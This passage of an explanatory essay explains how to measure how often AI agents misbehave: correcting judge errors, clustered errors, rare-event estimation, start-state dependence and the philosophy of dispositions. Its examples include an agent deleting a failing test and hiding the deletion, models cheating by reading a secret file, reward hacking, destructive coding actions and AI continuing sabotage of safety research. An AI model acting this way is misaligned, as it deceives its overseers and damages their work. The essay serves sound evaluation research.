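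If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, a true rate of 12 per cent produces an observed rate of 15.2 per cent (0.108 + 0.044). Per 100 rollouts, the judge misses about 1.2 deletions but adds about 4.4 false alarms. The distortion is much worse for rarer behaviour. At a true rate of 1 per cent, the same judge would flag nearly 6 per cent of rollouts, and about 85 per cent of those flags would be wrong.

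Solving the equation for p gives the correction

p = (q − f)/(t − f),

which takes 15.2 per cent back to 12. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for evaluations that a language model has graded. The evaluator estimates t and f from a calibration set, a sample of rollouts that people have also labelled.

The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty. Suppose this judge, rather than an infallible one, had flagged the 12 rollouts in 100. The corrected estimate would be 8.2 per cent, and converting both ends of the Wilson interval in the same way gives about 2 to 17 per cent. This interval is too narrow because it treats t and f as known. If the 0.05 for f came from 5 false alarms among 100 hand-labelled rollouts without B, the 95 per cent interval for f runs from about 2 to 11 per cent. Across that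 range, the corrected estimate falls from 11 per cent to 1 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator t − f is small, meaning that the judge flags rollouts with and without B at similar rates.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, includes this uncertainty in its final interval. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The study then repeated the calculation 10,000 times. Each repetition drew a random selection of the papers, drew a new sensitivity and specificity (1 − f) to reflect the uncertainty due to the calibration set's size, and applied the correction. The middle 95 per cent of the results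 formed the interval. A developer could do the same with rollouts in place of pairs.

If B is uncommon, it is often easier to have a person read every rollout the judge flags. This removes most of the false alarms, so only the missed cases still need correcting for. In the running example, a person reading about 15 flagged rollouts would confirm about 11, and dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of roughly 12 rollouts with B.

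Reading the flagged rollouts does not help if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge of live transaction agents, argues that a reported rate of 0 per cent can't bound the true rate without independent human labels. The study put the judge's recall (sensitivity) at about 0.2, although it measured this over kinds of failure, not individual turns. A developer who knows the sensitivity can still calculate a bound. With no flags in 300 rollouts, the rate of flags is below about 1 per cent. If the judge catches one case in five, the bound on the true rate of B is five times that, or about 5 per cent.

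### Comparing systems and batches

A judge's error rates may also differ between the systems it judges. De la Fuente and Conmy describe a case in their paper's appendix on measurement. They fine-tuned versions of the open model Qwen3-32B and measured how often each chose murder in test scenarios designed to provoke self-interested misbehaviour. A validation check showed that an earlier judge, based on GPT-4.1, had flagged murder about twice as often as it should have, and that the excess varied between versions. They used a judge based on Claude Sonnet instead for all the murder rates they report.

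An excess of the same proportion for every version would have left their ranking intact, but an uneven one can create a false difference between versions or hide a real one. The excess can be uneven even when the judge treats every version the same way. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 throughout, a version with a true rate of 12 per cent would appear at 15.2 per cent, an excess of about a quarter, while a version with a true rate of 4 per cent would appear at 8.4 per cent, more than double. The correction formula handles this case, but it fails if t and f differ between systems. To check whether they do, the evaluator needs hand-labelled rollouts from each system.

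De la Fuente and Conmy also found that results could shift between batches of runs measured on different occasions. In one comparison, two versions seemed to differ by 8.3 percentage points, but the gap fell to 0.2 points when they measured both versions together. Some of the original gap may have been sampling noise. Two systems with the same true rate of 40 per cent, measured on 300 runs each, would differ by at least 8.3 points about 4 per cent of the time, so a project that makes many comparisons will find some gaps this large by chance. The rest could have come from anything that changed between the sessions, such as the serving software.

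Their remedy works whatever the cause. They run the versions they want to compare in one session where possible. Otherwise, they remeasure the original, untuned model in each batch and combine batches only if that measurement agrees with the earlier ones. The developer could likewise rerun the unmodified agent from s₁ alongside any new version. Last month's result of 12 in 100 is a poor baseline, particularly if the provider may have updated the model since. This check also has a margin of error. If the unmodified agent showed the behaviour in 20 of 100 runs this time, that would be weak evidence of drift, since two sets of 100 runs with the same underlying rate could easily differ by 8.

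### Rollouts from several states

So far all the rollouts have started from one state. An interval for an average over several states must account for the fact that rollouts from the same state resemble one another more than rollouts from different states do. If an evaluator ran ten rollouts from each of ten projects with a failing test and again found 12 deletions in 100, it would therefore be a mistake to report the same interval of 7 to 20 per cent.

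Suppose nine of the deletions came from one project, three from another and none from the other eight. Treating the 100 rollouts as independent gives a standard error (the estimated standard deviation of the overall rate) of about 3 percentage points. But the evaluator sampled only ten projects, with deletion rates of 90 per cent in one, 30 per cent in another and zero in the rest. The standard error calculated from those ten rates is about 9 points. A different choice of ten projects might easily have left out the one that supplied most of the deletions.

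Miller uses the clustered standard error for such data. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for each pair of results from the same cluster. This term is positive when both results lie on the same side of the overall average, so clusters whose members agree increase the standard error. If all results within a cluster were identical, each cluster would count as a single observation. On three benchmarks with groups of related questions, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large as the ordinary ones. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes the calculation.

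The method also shows how to divide a budget between states and rollouts. With G states and K rollouts from each, the variance of the overall rate is

(V + W/K)/G,

where V is the variance of the true rates between states and W the average variance of a single outcome within a state. More rollouts per state reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, with rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Going from one rollout per state to two cuts the total variance by a third, and going to six cuts it by five ninths, but no number of rollouts can cut it by more than two thirds. After that, only more states help. For an average over states, many states with a few rollouts each are therefore usually the better buy. For p(s₁) itself, all the rollouts have to come from s₁.

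The interval from clustered results applies only to the kinds of states the evaluator sampled. It also requires a reasonable number of states, since ten projects are too few to estimate V well if one of them dominates the results.

### Rare behaviour

A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 rollouts is easy to miss in testing, because 100 rollouts would show no occurrence about 90 per cent of the time. Over 100,000 uses, the same rate would produce about 100 occurrences, usually between 80 and 120. The developer would need 2,995 clean rollouts to exclude this rate with 95 per cent confidence, which may be practical for a short coding task but not for one that takes hours. In practice, the uses would also start from many different states. The expected number of occurrences is then the sum of the rates for each use, so 100 occurrences could come from a small risk in every use or from a near-certain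 occurrence in a small number of them.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost of measuring a rare output from a single fixed input with importance sampling. They sample from an altered model that produces the output more often, and then reweight the results to recover the rate for the original. To alter the model, they add a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. Each answer x then gets the weight

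w(x) = P_original(x)/P_altered(x),

and the estimated rate is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers divided by the total number of answers. Suppose that the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model once in 5. The harmful answers then have an average weight of 1/2,000. Among 500 samples there would be about 100 of them, and the estimate would be 100 × (1/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would almost certainly have produced none.

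Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from direct sampling, which used 10,000 answers per request, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't apply it to a closed model. They tested it only on single replies from models without extended reasoning. They give a formula for longer conversations, but in that formula each rollout's weight is a product of one factor for each token the model writes. Over thousands of tokens, small differences between the models can multiply until a few rollouts dominate the estimate.

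Another approach samples only the original model but periodically shifts the sampling budget towards the partial outputs that seem most likely to lead to the rare event. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. To apply it to the deleted test, suppose that 20 of 100 rollouts from s₁ reach a second failed repair. The developer could restore each of those 20 states five times and continue all 100 copies, each with a fifth of its parent's weight. If 5 of the copies then show B, the estimated rate from this branch is 5 × (1/5)/100, or 1 per cent. This gives the developer 100 chances to see the deletion after a second failure, compared with 20 under ordinary sampling. Copies of the same parent share a history, so they count as a cluster and not as independent rollouts.

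The hard part is knowing which partial runs are likely to end in the event. The ideal score for a partial run is the probability that it will, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) observes that, before the first token, this score is the probability the evaluator is trying to estimate. A rough score, such as the number of failed repairs, may still greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed, but a bad one directs rollouts to the wrong branches and can make the estimate less precise than simple counting.

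Sometimes an evaluator wants to know how likely the behaviour is in the worst of many states, most of which nobody will test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this by extrapolating from the highest rates they have measured. They estimate the probability p of the behaviour for each of, say, 1,000 inputs, and convert it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger sets of inputs than they have tested.

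Suppose, for example, that one input in 10 has a rate of at least 0.1 per cent, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 5 per cent. The values of −log p are 6.9 and 3.0, so a hundredfold increase in the number of inputs divides −log p by 2.3. If the line continues, another hundredfold increase should divide it by 2.3 again, to 1.3. One input in 100,000 would then have a rate of at least 27 per cent, even if no input in the test had a rate near that.

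Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the highest rate among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings, they came that close 72 per cent of the time, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, instead of the overall rate of harmful answers. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which estimated rates by sampling 100 answers per request, or 500 where occurrences were rare, also gave accurate forecasts.

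The extrapolation is across inputs, so it can't refine the estimate of p(s₁) when the behaviour occurs in 0 of 300 samples from s₁. It also assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their sample. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, one unusual input can change the forecast considerably.

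A newer method for closed models also works across inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones. Eshra and colleagues find the most severe responses in a first sample, generate new prompts that produce responses at least as severe, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, three stages reach a 1-in-1,000 event. They report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they always take the model's most probable token, so all the variation comes from the prompts. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they caution against reading the results as rates in real use.

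OpenAI has used direct counting on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations with an earlier model, keep the opening of each one, and have the new model write the next response. This method samples from many restored states instead of repeatedly from one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they used about 1.3 million conversations, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed their predictions before seeing any data from real use. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, with some errors of up to about tenfold, and that the method can't reliably detect behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

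## How the rate depends on where in the run sampling starts

The rate of 12 deletions in 100 rollouts was measured from s₁, the start of the task. Each later step has its own recurrence rate, and a simple rule connects the rates.

### The averaging rule

From a state s, one action and the environment's answer take the agent to one of many possible next states. Let P(s′|s) be the probability that the next state is s′. Every rollout from s passes through exactly one next state, so the law of total probability gives

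p(s) = Σ P(s′|s) · p(s′),

where the sum covers all the possible next states. The rate at one step is the average of the rates at the possible next steps, weighted by how likely the agent is to reach each of them.

Suppose that in 15 per cent of runs the agent opens by reasoning about how the developer will check the result. After that opening, it deletes the test and hides the deletion 80 per cent of the time. In the other 85 per cent of runs it starts with the failing test itself, and never deletes it. The rate from the start is then

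p(s₁) = 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0 = 0.12.

If the recorded run began with the opening about checking, that opening is part of the history at s₂. A hundred rollouts from s₂ would then show B about 80 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 71 to 87 per cent, compared with 7 to 20 per cent from s₁. Both results are correct for their own start states. The intervals account for chance in the rollouts but not for the choice of start state, so a rate published without its start state can be very misleading.

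A developer who wants to know how often this task will end in a hidden deletion needs the 12 per cent rate, while one who has seen the agent open this way needs the 80 per cent rate to predict what follows. The higher rate could justify a monitor that stops any run with that opening. In this example, the monitor would prevent every hidden deletion and interrupt three harmless runs for every 12 harmful ones. But the developer cannot calculate the 12 per cent rate from the 80 per cent rate without knowing how common the opening is, and one transcript shows only that it occurred once.

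The rule also limits how common high-rate states can be. If more than 15 per cent of runs reached a state with a rate of 80 per cent or higher, those runs alone would make p(s₁) greater than 12 per cent. In general, the share of runs that ever reach a state with a rate of c or higher is at most p(s₁)/c.

The average change in the rate from one step to the next is zero, so if one opening raises the rate, alternatives must lower it. This doesn't hold along a transcript that the developer chose because it shows B, where the rate begins at 12 per cent and ends at 100, when the outcome is settled. The rate will rise overall along such a run whatever the agent is like. Where it rises is useful information, but the rise alone is no evidence that long runs make the agent behave worse.

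The developer can also use the rule to check a restored state. Among the 100 rollouts from s₁, about 15 will have the opening about checking, and about 12 of those will show B. If rollouts from the restored s₂ show B much less often than that, the restoration may have changed something. The check is rough, because 12 out of 15 is compatible with any rate from about 55 to 93 per cent, and the 15 openings will differ in wording while s₂ contains only one of them.

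### What each starting point measures

Suppose that, after the opening about checking, the agent repairs the function in 16 per cent of rollouts. In the other 84 per cent, two attempted repairs fail and the agent reaches a state like s₇, from which it deletes the test and hides the deletion 95 per cent of the time. Multiplying 0.84 by 0.95 gives about 0.80, which matches the rate at s₂.

| Start of the rollouts | Rate of B | What the rate describes |
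|---|---|---|
| s₁, before the agent has acted | 12% | How often the task ends in a hidden deletion |
| s₂, after the opening about checking | 80% | How often it does so after this opening |
| s₇, after two failed repairs | 95% | What the agent does when it is stuck, with this history |
| During step 7, after the agent has written that it will delete the test | 99% | How reliably the agent carries out a written plan |

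Sampling from the task's start is the right way to predict what users will experience, because it includes every route to the behaviour in its natural proportion. But it takes the most compute when the behaviour is rare, since most rollouts never reach a state where the behaviour is likely.

At s₇ the agent has yet to choose whether to try a third repair, report that the test still fails, ask the developer or delete the test, so starting there concentrates the rollouts on this choice. But the state includes the agent's earlier reasoning as well as the two failed repairs. In this example, a run that began with the failing test itself could also arrive at two failed repairs, with identical files on disk and only the earlier reasoning different, and its rate would be 0 instead of 95 per cent.

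The 99 per cent is the least informative figure in the table, because sampling started after the agent had written its plan to delete the test. An agent that makes such a plan once in a million runs could have the same rate from that point, if it normally does what it has just written. The run has probably passed its point of commitment, the last step at which resampling the decision still changes the probability of the outcome. A low rate would be more informative, because it would mean that the agent often abandons such plans.

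B also has two parts, deleting the test and concealing the deletion, which the agent settles at different times. At s₉ the agent has already deleted the test but has not yet written its report, so rollouts from s₉ measure how often it conceals the deletion. A developer who is mainly worried about honesty should start there, while one who is worried about lost tests should start earlier and count every deletion, disclosed or not.

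### Sudden changes

The rate can stay flat for a long time and then change within a single word. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tracked how the probabilities of GPT-3.5's possible final answers changed from token to token on seven evaluation tasks. At each token of one answer the model had written, they tried every alternative token with a high enough probability and sampled many continuations from each. They then applied the averaging rule to single tokens, weighting the results from each by its probability.

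In one question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token of the model's reasoning, when the outcomes suddenly concentrated on a wrong answer, Mia Sara. By the averaging rule, most of the earlier correct answers must have come from continuations with a different 34th token. Bigelow and colleagues found abrupt changes in many answers, some at punctuation marks. This shows that such jumps occur, but GPT-3.5 is an old model and the answers were short, so it doesn't establish how common jumps are in the long runs of current agents.

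To find a jump in the deleted-test run, the developer could start with 20 rollouts each from s₁, s₄ and s₇, then sample from more steps where the rate changes most. With rates of 12 and 80 per cent, B would appear in about 2 and 16 of 20 rollouts, which is easily enough to tell the rates apart. The developer would miss a rate that rose and fell again between two of the chosen steps.

### The secret number

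Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found an early split of this kind in an agent that sometimes cheats. The agent has to find a secret number by submitting guesses to a program, which replies that the number is higher or lower but is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The program's source code reveals which file holds the number, and the agent cheats if it reads that file instead of working the number out. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI, cheated in 76.8 per cent of runs. Kimi K2.5, a more capable model, cheated in 6 of 99.

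Kimi K2 Thinking often reasons for more than 300 paragraphs before its first guess. When it considered cheating in this reasoning, it did so at a median of 88 per cent of the way through. Someone reading a single transcript would naturally take that as the point where the model decided whether to cheat.

Singh and colleagues looked for earlier signs by measuring, after each paragraph, the probability that the model would begin the next one with "But maybe we can cheat", a phrase it often used. The cheating rate was about 80 per cent throughout in runs where this probability climbed, but fell to a low level almost at once in runs where it dropped. They then picked one run at random from each group, restarted the model from every tenth paragraph, and got similar curves. The rate had therefore largely settled long before the text mentioned cheating, although they tested this directly in only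 two runs.

The first paragraph of a run can change how often the model cheats, though it doesn't fully determine whether it will. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 96 of 147 rollouts (65 per cent) that continued from one opening paragraph, which Singh and colleagues had written to resemble the model's own, and in 63 of 167 (38 per cent) that continued from another. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is about 17 to 38 percentage points.

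For Kimi K2.5 the contrast was much larger. Singh and colleagues took one of its six cheating runs, kept only the first paragraph and sampled 29 continuations. The model cheated in 25 of them, or 86 per cent, compared with 6 per cent from the start of the task. In that paragraph, the model notes that it may not write Python code to help itself and must run commands instead, and it speculates about how the program for submitting guesses works. It doesn't mention cheating. By the averaging rule, openings with a rate this high can make up at most about 7 per cent of the model's runs, since 6 divided by 86 is about 0.07. An evaluator who sampled from only one of these two points would therefore judge K2.5 a rare or a habitual cheat depending on which they chose.

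The same calculation may not work for Kimi K2 Thinking, because its published figures seem to come from different sets of runs. If the model cheated in 80 per cent of runs in the climbing group and almost never in the others, an overall rate of 76.8 per cent would put about 96 per cent of runs in the climbing group. But the model considered cheating in its opening reasoning in only 47.5 per cent of runs, and Singh and colleagues report that this predicted actual cheating very well. It could not have done so in a set where the model cheated in 76.8 per cent of runs, because in at least 29 per cent of them the model would have cheated without considering it beforehand. The split into two groups is well supported, but their sizes are unclear.

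Singh and colleagues also scored how much of the first ten paragraphs dealt with the rules, the grading and what the task's designers expected, rather than the search for the number. More of this reasoning correlated with more cheating, but the restarts left the openings unchanged, so they can't establish that the reasoning caused the cheating.

### Evaluations that continue recorded sessions

AI companies now use recorded sessions as start states in pre-release tests. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's pre-release tests, describes one such evaluation. Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or the older Claude Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. It cut each session immediately before the destructive action, had each model generate one new action, and used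 another model to judge whether the new action was destructive.

The rates were below 50 per cent for both models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the destructive actions were abnormal. The way the sessions were selected strengthens this argument, since states that evaluators choose because something went wrong there are disproportionately likely to have high rates. For example, if an agent had a 1 per cent chance of acting destructively at each of 900 moments and a 50 per cent chance at each of another 100, it would do so about 59 times, 9 at the low-rate moments and 50 at the high-rate ones. Cutting those 59 sessions just before the destructive action and sampling the action again would give a rate of about 43 per cent, although the average over all 1,000 moments is only 5.9 per cent.

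However, sampling one new action per session cannot show how the rate varies between sessions. An average of 43 per cent could mean that every session had a rate of 43 per cent, or that 43 per cent of sessions led to destruction every time and the rest never did. The second case would be more worrying, because the agent would be reliably destructive in particular situations. Sampling two new actions per session would distinguish the cases, since both actions would be destructive in about 18 per cent of sessions in the first case and 43 per cent in the second.

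Selection also complicates comparisons between models. Anthropic warns that a new model which behaves equally badly, but in different situations, would look better than the model whose failures supplied the sessions. To guard against this, the evaluation used sessions from both models. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets, including the one drawn from its own failures and those of its earlier versions, so the direction of the result is fairly secure. The size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions were used as the starting point. Prefill awareness may also have contributed to this dependence, since each model continued some of the other's sessions.

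OpenAI's simulations of deployment avoid this kind of selection by drawing conversations at random. The conversations came from an older model, but they were a reasonable substitute for the new model's own. Williams and colleagues estimate that, if the simulated environment had otherwise been perfect, using them would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold for GPT-5.4. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused larger errors. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the intended work). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2 in real use.

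Both companies' tests cover only the next action or response, whereas p(s) covers the rest of the run, so the two rates can differ greatly. An agent with a 2 per cent chance of a destructive action at each step has a 64 per cent chance of taking at least one in 50 steps, if the chance stays the same throughout.

Starting from the beginning of real tasks has a different weakness, because rollouts from ordinary prompts reach unusual late states only about as often as ordinary use does. Before allowing internal use of Mythos Preview in coding tools, Anthropic spent 24 hours on about a dozen checks, one of which ran the model on a week of real prompts from its staff's coding agents. None of these checks caught the most concerning behaviour, which later appeared in internal use. Anthropic attributes this partly to too little testing of long runs and partly to the worst behaviour being so rare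 that finding it takes many transcripts.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests whether a model acting as an AI safety research agent sabotages the work, and it uses two start points. In the unprompted test, the agent starts with an ordinary task. In the continuation test, the history already contains reasoning and actions that begin an act of sabotage. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage in any of the four models in its first round, but Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases. The table gives the continuation rates from that round and from a second round, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

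| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% (preview version) | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12%, then 7% in a later version | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not tested | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 0.1% |

The second round used more realistic scenarios and the released versions of the older models. Either change, or both, could explain why the rate for Mythos Preview fell from 7 to 1.7 per cent, so only rates within the same column are comparable.

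The averaging rule explains how a model can score zero on one test and 7 per cent on the other. From an ordinary start, its rate of completed sabotage is roughly the probability that it begins sabotage multiplied by the probability that it then continues. If it began in 1 run in 10,000 and continued in 7 per cent of those, it would complete sabotage about 7 times in a million runs, far too rarely for the unprompted test to detect. The real figure could be higher, because the histories in the continuation test were generated for the purpose, and a model that had begun the sabotage itself might be more inclined to finish it. The institute's testers caution that the continuation rate is not a direct proxy for behaviour in use. They still consider it worth measuring, because an agent may come across sabotage already under way, and it matters whether the agent reports it or continues it.

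For Opus 5, the 0.1 per cent is 2 cases in 1,482 samples. If the samples were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be about 0.02 to 0.5 per cent. But they came from a limited range of scenarios, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. All the models could tell these tests from real use when asked to, so they might behave differently in a real session.

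## When a recurring behaviour counts as a stable disposition

In the running example, the agent deletes the test and hides the deletion in 95 per cent of rollouts from s₇. This alone does not show that the agent is disposed to delete tests it cannot fix, because that claim also covers situations the developer has not sampled. Philosophers have argued for decades about what it means to say that something has a disposition, and several of their puzzles have practical counterparts in agent testing.

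### What a disposition is

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, because "fragile" describes what the glass would do. On the traditional account, called the simple conditional analysis, an object is disposed to give a certain response to a trigger if and only if it would give that response if the trigger occurred. The glass is fragile if it would break when struck.

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, accepts that C. B. Martin refuted this analysis. In Martin's best-known case, a dead wire is attached to a device that makes it live the instant a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the conditional is true, but the untouched wire is not disposed to conduct. If the device instead makes a live wire dead on contact, the wire is disposed to conduct but the conditional is false. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, states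 that the conditional is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition. Dispositions that appear or vanish when the trigger occurs are called finkish.

On Lewis's repair, an object has a disposition only if it has some intrinsic property which, if the object kept it for long enough, would combine with the trigger to cause the response. The dead wire has no such property until the device acts. But the repair does not deal with masks, where the object keeps all its properties and something else blocks the response. *Teleological Dispositions* gives the example of a poison, which is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it even though it would not kill someone who also took the antidote.

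Both cases have counterparts in software. Suppose a provider's safety filter hands the session to a different model as soon as the agent opens a test file. The original model never deletes a test in any rollout, but only because the filter replaces it first. Read-only test files work like an antidote. In *ImpossibleBench*, they reduced cheating without any change to the models. A low rate then accurately describes the system with its filter and file permissions, but it becomes misleading when someone moves the model to a system without them.

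Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that analyses of dispositions in terms of conditionals face five more problems, even when they are designed to avoid finks and masks. First, a sturdy concrete block is not fragile just because it might shatter if it landed on one particular corner at one particular angle (an Achilles' heel). Second, if the block happens to be about to fall in exactly that way, it is true that it would break if it fell, so the analysis wrongly classifies it as fragile (accidental closeness). Third, one glass can be more fragile than another, but a conditional is only true or false. Fourth, the standard for calling something fragile shifts with the context. Fifth, some dispositions, such as talkativeness, have no particular trigger.

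Their proposal replaces the single conditional with a large number of precise ones, one for each way the trigger could occur. An object has the disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of these cases, and the larger the proportion, the stronger the disposition. The concrete block would break in very few of the possible falls. Vetter argues in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that the cases have to be maximally specific, each describing the object's whole surroundings. A restored start state comes unusually close to such a case, so the proposal suits agents well. On this view, the 95 per cent rate at s₇ is the result for one of the very many cases covered by the claim "disposed to delete tests it cannot fix". Unless other cases turn out the same way, s₇ is like the rare fall in which the block lands on its bad corner and breaks.

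Philosophers have not settled how to analyse dispositions. Gebharter and Fischer (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, note that no account based on conditionals yet handles all the counterexamples, and propose a causal account instead. It can also be hard to say what counts as the trigger or the response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether splintering, or the collapse of a house of cards, displays fragility. The developer faced the same question when deciding whether marking a test to be skipped should count as B.

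### Chance and the reference class

From most states, an agent that samples its actions might or might not delete the test, so it is false that it *would* delete it and also false that it would not. In *Minkish dispositions*, Alan Hájek calls a disposition "minkish" if a thing has it even though it might not display it when the trigger occurs, and he regards such cases as entirely familiar. Almost every disposition of a sampled agent is minkish, so the average rate at which the agent shows B across cases has to replace the proportion of cases in which it would show B.

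Philosophers disagree about what those rates are. On the frequency view, a probability is the share of outcomes of some kind in a long series. Karl Popper objected by imagining a few throws of a fair die inserted into a long series of throws of a loaded die that shows six a quarter of the time. Sixes still make up about a quarter of the series, but the chance of a six on each fair throw is one in six. Popper concluded that a probability is a propensity of the conditions that generate an outcome, and that a single event can therefore have one.

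Language models fit this reading well because the software computes each token's probability before drawing the token. The system, the complete start state and B together determine p(s).

Claims about the agent in general face the reference class problem, which Hájek discussed in "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007). Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can differ from one class to the next. The deletion belongs to the class of runs from s₇, where the rate is 95 per cent, and to the class of runs from s₁, where it is 12 per cent. It might also belong to the class of all the agent's tasks with a failing test, with a rate of 3 per cent, and to the class of all its coding tasks, with a rate of 0.2 per cent. Hájek argues that the problem affects every main interpretation of probability, including Popper's, and that conditional probabilities are the basic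 ones. For the developer, this means that "how likely is this agent to delete a test?" has no answer until someone specifies the class of situations and how much each situation should count.

### Four properties that are easy to run together

Repeatedly sampling an agent from one state and seeing the same behaviour supports only the claim that the behaviour is repeatable from that state. Concluding that the agent is disposed to behave that way requires several further premises, which usually go unstated.

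| Property | What the evaluator varies | How the developer could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Only the random draws | Run 100 rollouts from s₇ |
| Robustness | Details that should not matter | Rename the test, reword the instruction, add unrelated files |
| Breadth | The situation | Sample stuck states from 40 other projects |
| Persistence | The date, the model version, the harness | Run the same set again next month and after each update |

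Calling a behaviour robust tacitly assumes that its rate does not depend on some incidental detail of the state s. Suppose the failing test carries a comment dated 2014, and that without the comment the rate at s₇ falls from 95 to 10 per cent. The behaviour was repeatable, but the developer had found a tendency to delete tests that look old.

Breadth requires s to be typical of the situations that the claim covers. A state chosen because of an incident probably isn't typical, and the developer chose s₇ because the agent deleted the test there. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem called circular analysis. Evaluators who see no misconduct in a scenario often modify it until they do. If they then remove one feature, such as a threat to replace the model, the rate of misconduct will tend to fall whether or not that feature mattered. For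 example, suppose 50 versions of a scenario all have a true rate of 5 per cent, and an evaluator runs each one 20 times. There is a 55 per cent chance that at least one version shows the behaviour four or more times, an apparent rate of at least 20 per cent. When the evaluator removes the threat from that version and runs it again, the rate will probably drop back towards 5 per cent, and the threat will seem to have been the cause.

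A behaviour counts as persistent only if the tested system is the one people will use. Providers update their models and developers change their harnesses, so a result can go out of date within weeks.

When one of these premises fails, the developer can usually still make a narrower claim. For example, an agent that deletes only old-looking tests still has a disposition, and it is fairly useful to know about. A stable disposition can also be weak. Strength is how often the behaviour occurs, and stability is how little that rate changes over the stated range. An agent that deletes one test in a hundred, in every project and every version, has a weak but very stable disposition.

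### Two agents that misbehave in 30 per cent of runs

Suppose an evaluator runs two agents once in each of 1,000 situations, and each agent misbehaves in about 300. The uniform agent has a 30 per cent chance of misbehaving in every situation. The patchy agent always misbehaves in 30 per cent of the situations and never in the rest. The evaluator cannot tell from these outcomes which agent is which without already knowing what distinguishes the situations where the patchy agent misbehaves.

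A second rollout from each start state is enough to tell the two agents apart. The uniform agent's two rollouts disagree in 42 per cent of situations (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), while the patchy agent's never do.

The reason is a split in the variance. Let Y be 1 if a rollout shows B and 0 if it does not, and let p̄ be the average rate over all situations. By the law of total variance,

Var(Y) = W + V,

where, as before, W is the average variance within a state, here p(s)(1 − p(s)), and V is the variance of p(s) between states. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the total is always p̄(1 − p̄). Both agents have a total of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and one run per situation reveals nothing more. For the uniform agent, all of it is within states, so W is 0.21 and V is 0. For the patchy agent, it is the other way round.

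Two independent rollouts from a state both show B with probability p(s)². The share of states where both show B therefore estimates the average of p(s)², and subtracting p̄² gives V. For the patchy agent, V is 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21, and for the uniform agent it is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. With more than two rollouts per state, the evaluator can calculate the variance of the observed rates and subtract the part due to sampling noise, which is W/K for K rollouts.

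Restoring one state many times would also separate the two agents, but it could misrepresent the patchy one. If the evaluator picks a state because the agent misbehaved there, the patchy agent will misbehave in every rollout and look like an agent that always misbehaves, although it behaves perfectly in 70 per cent of situations.

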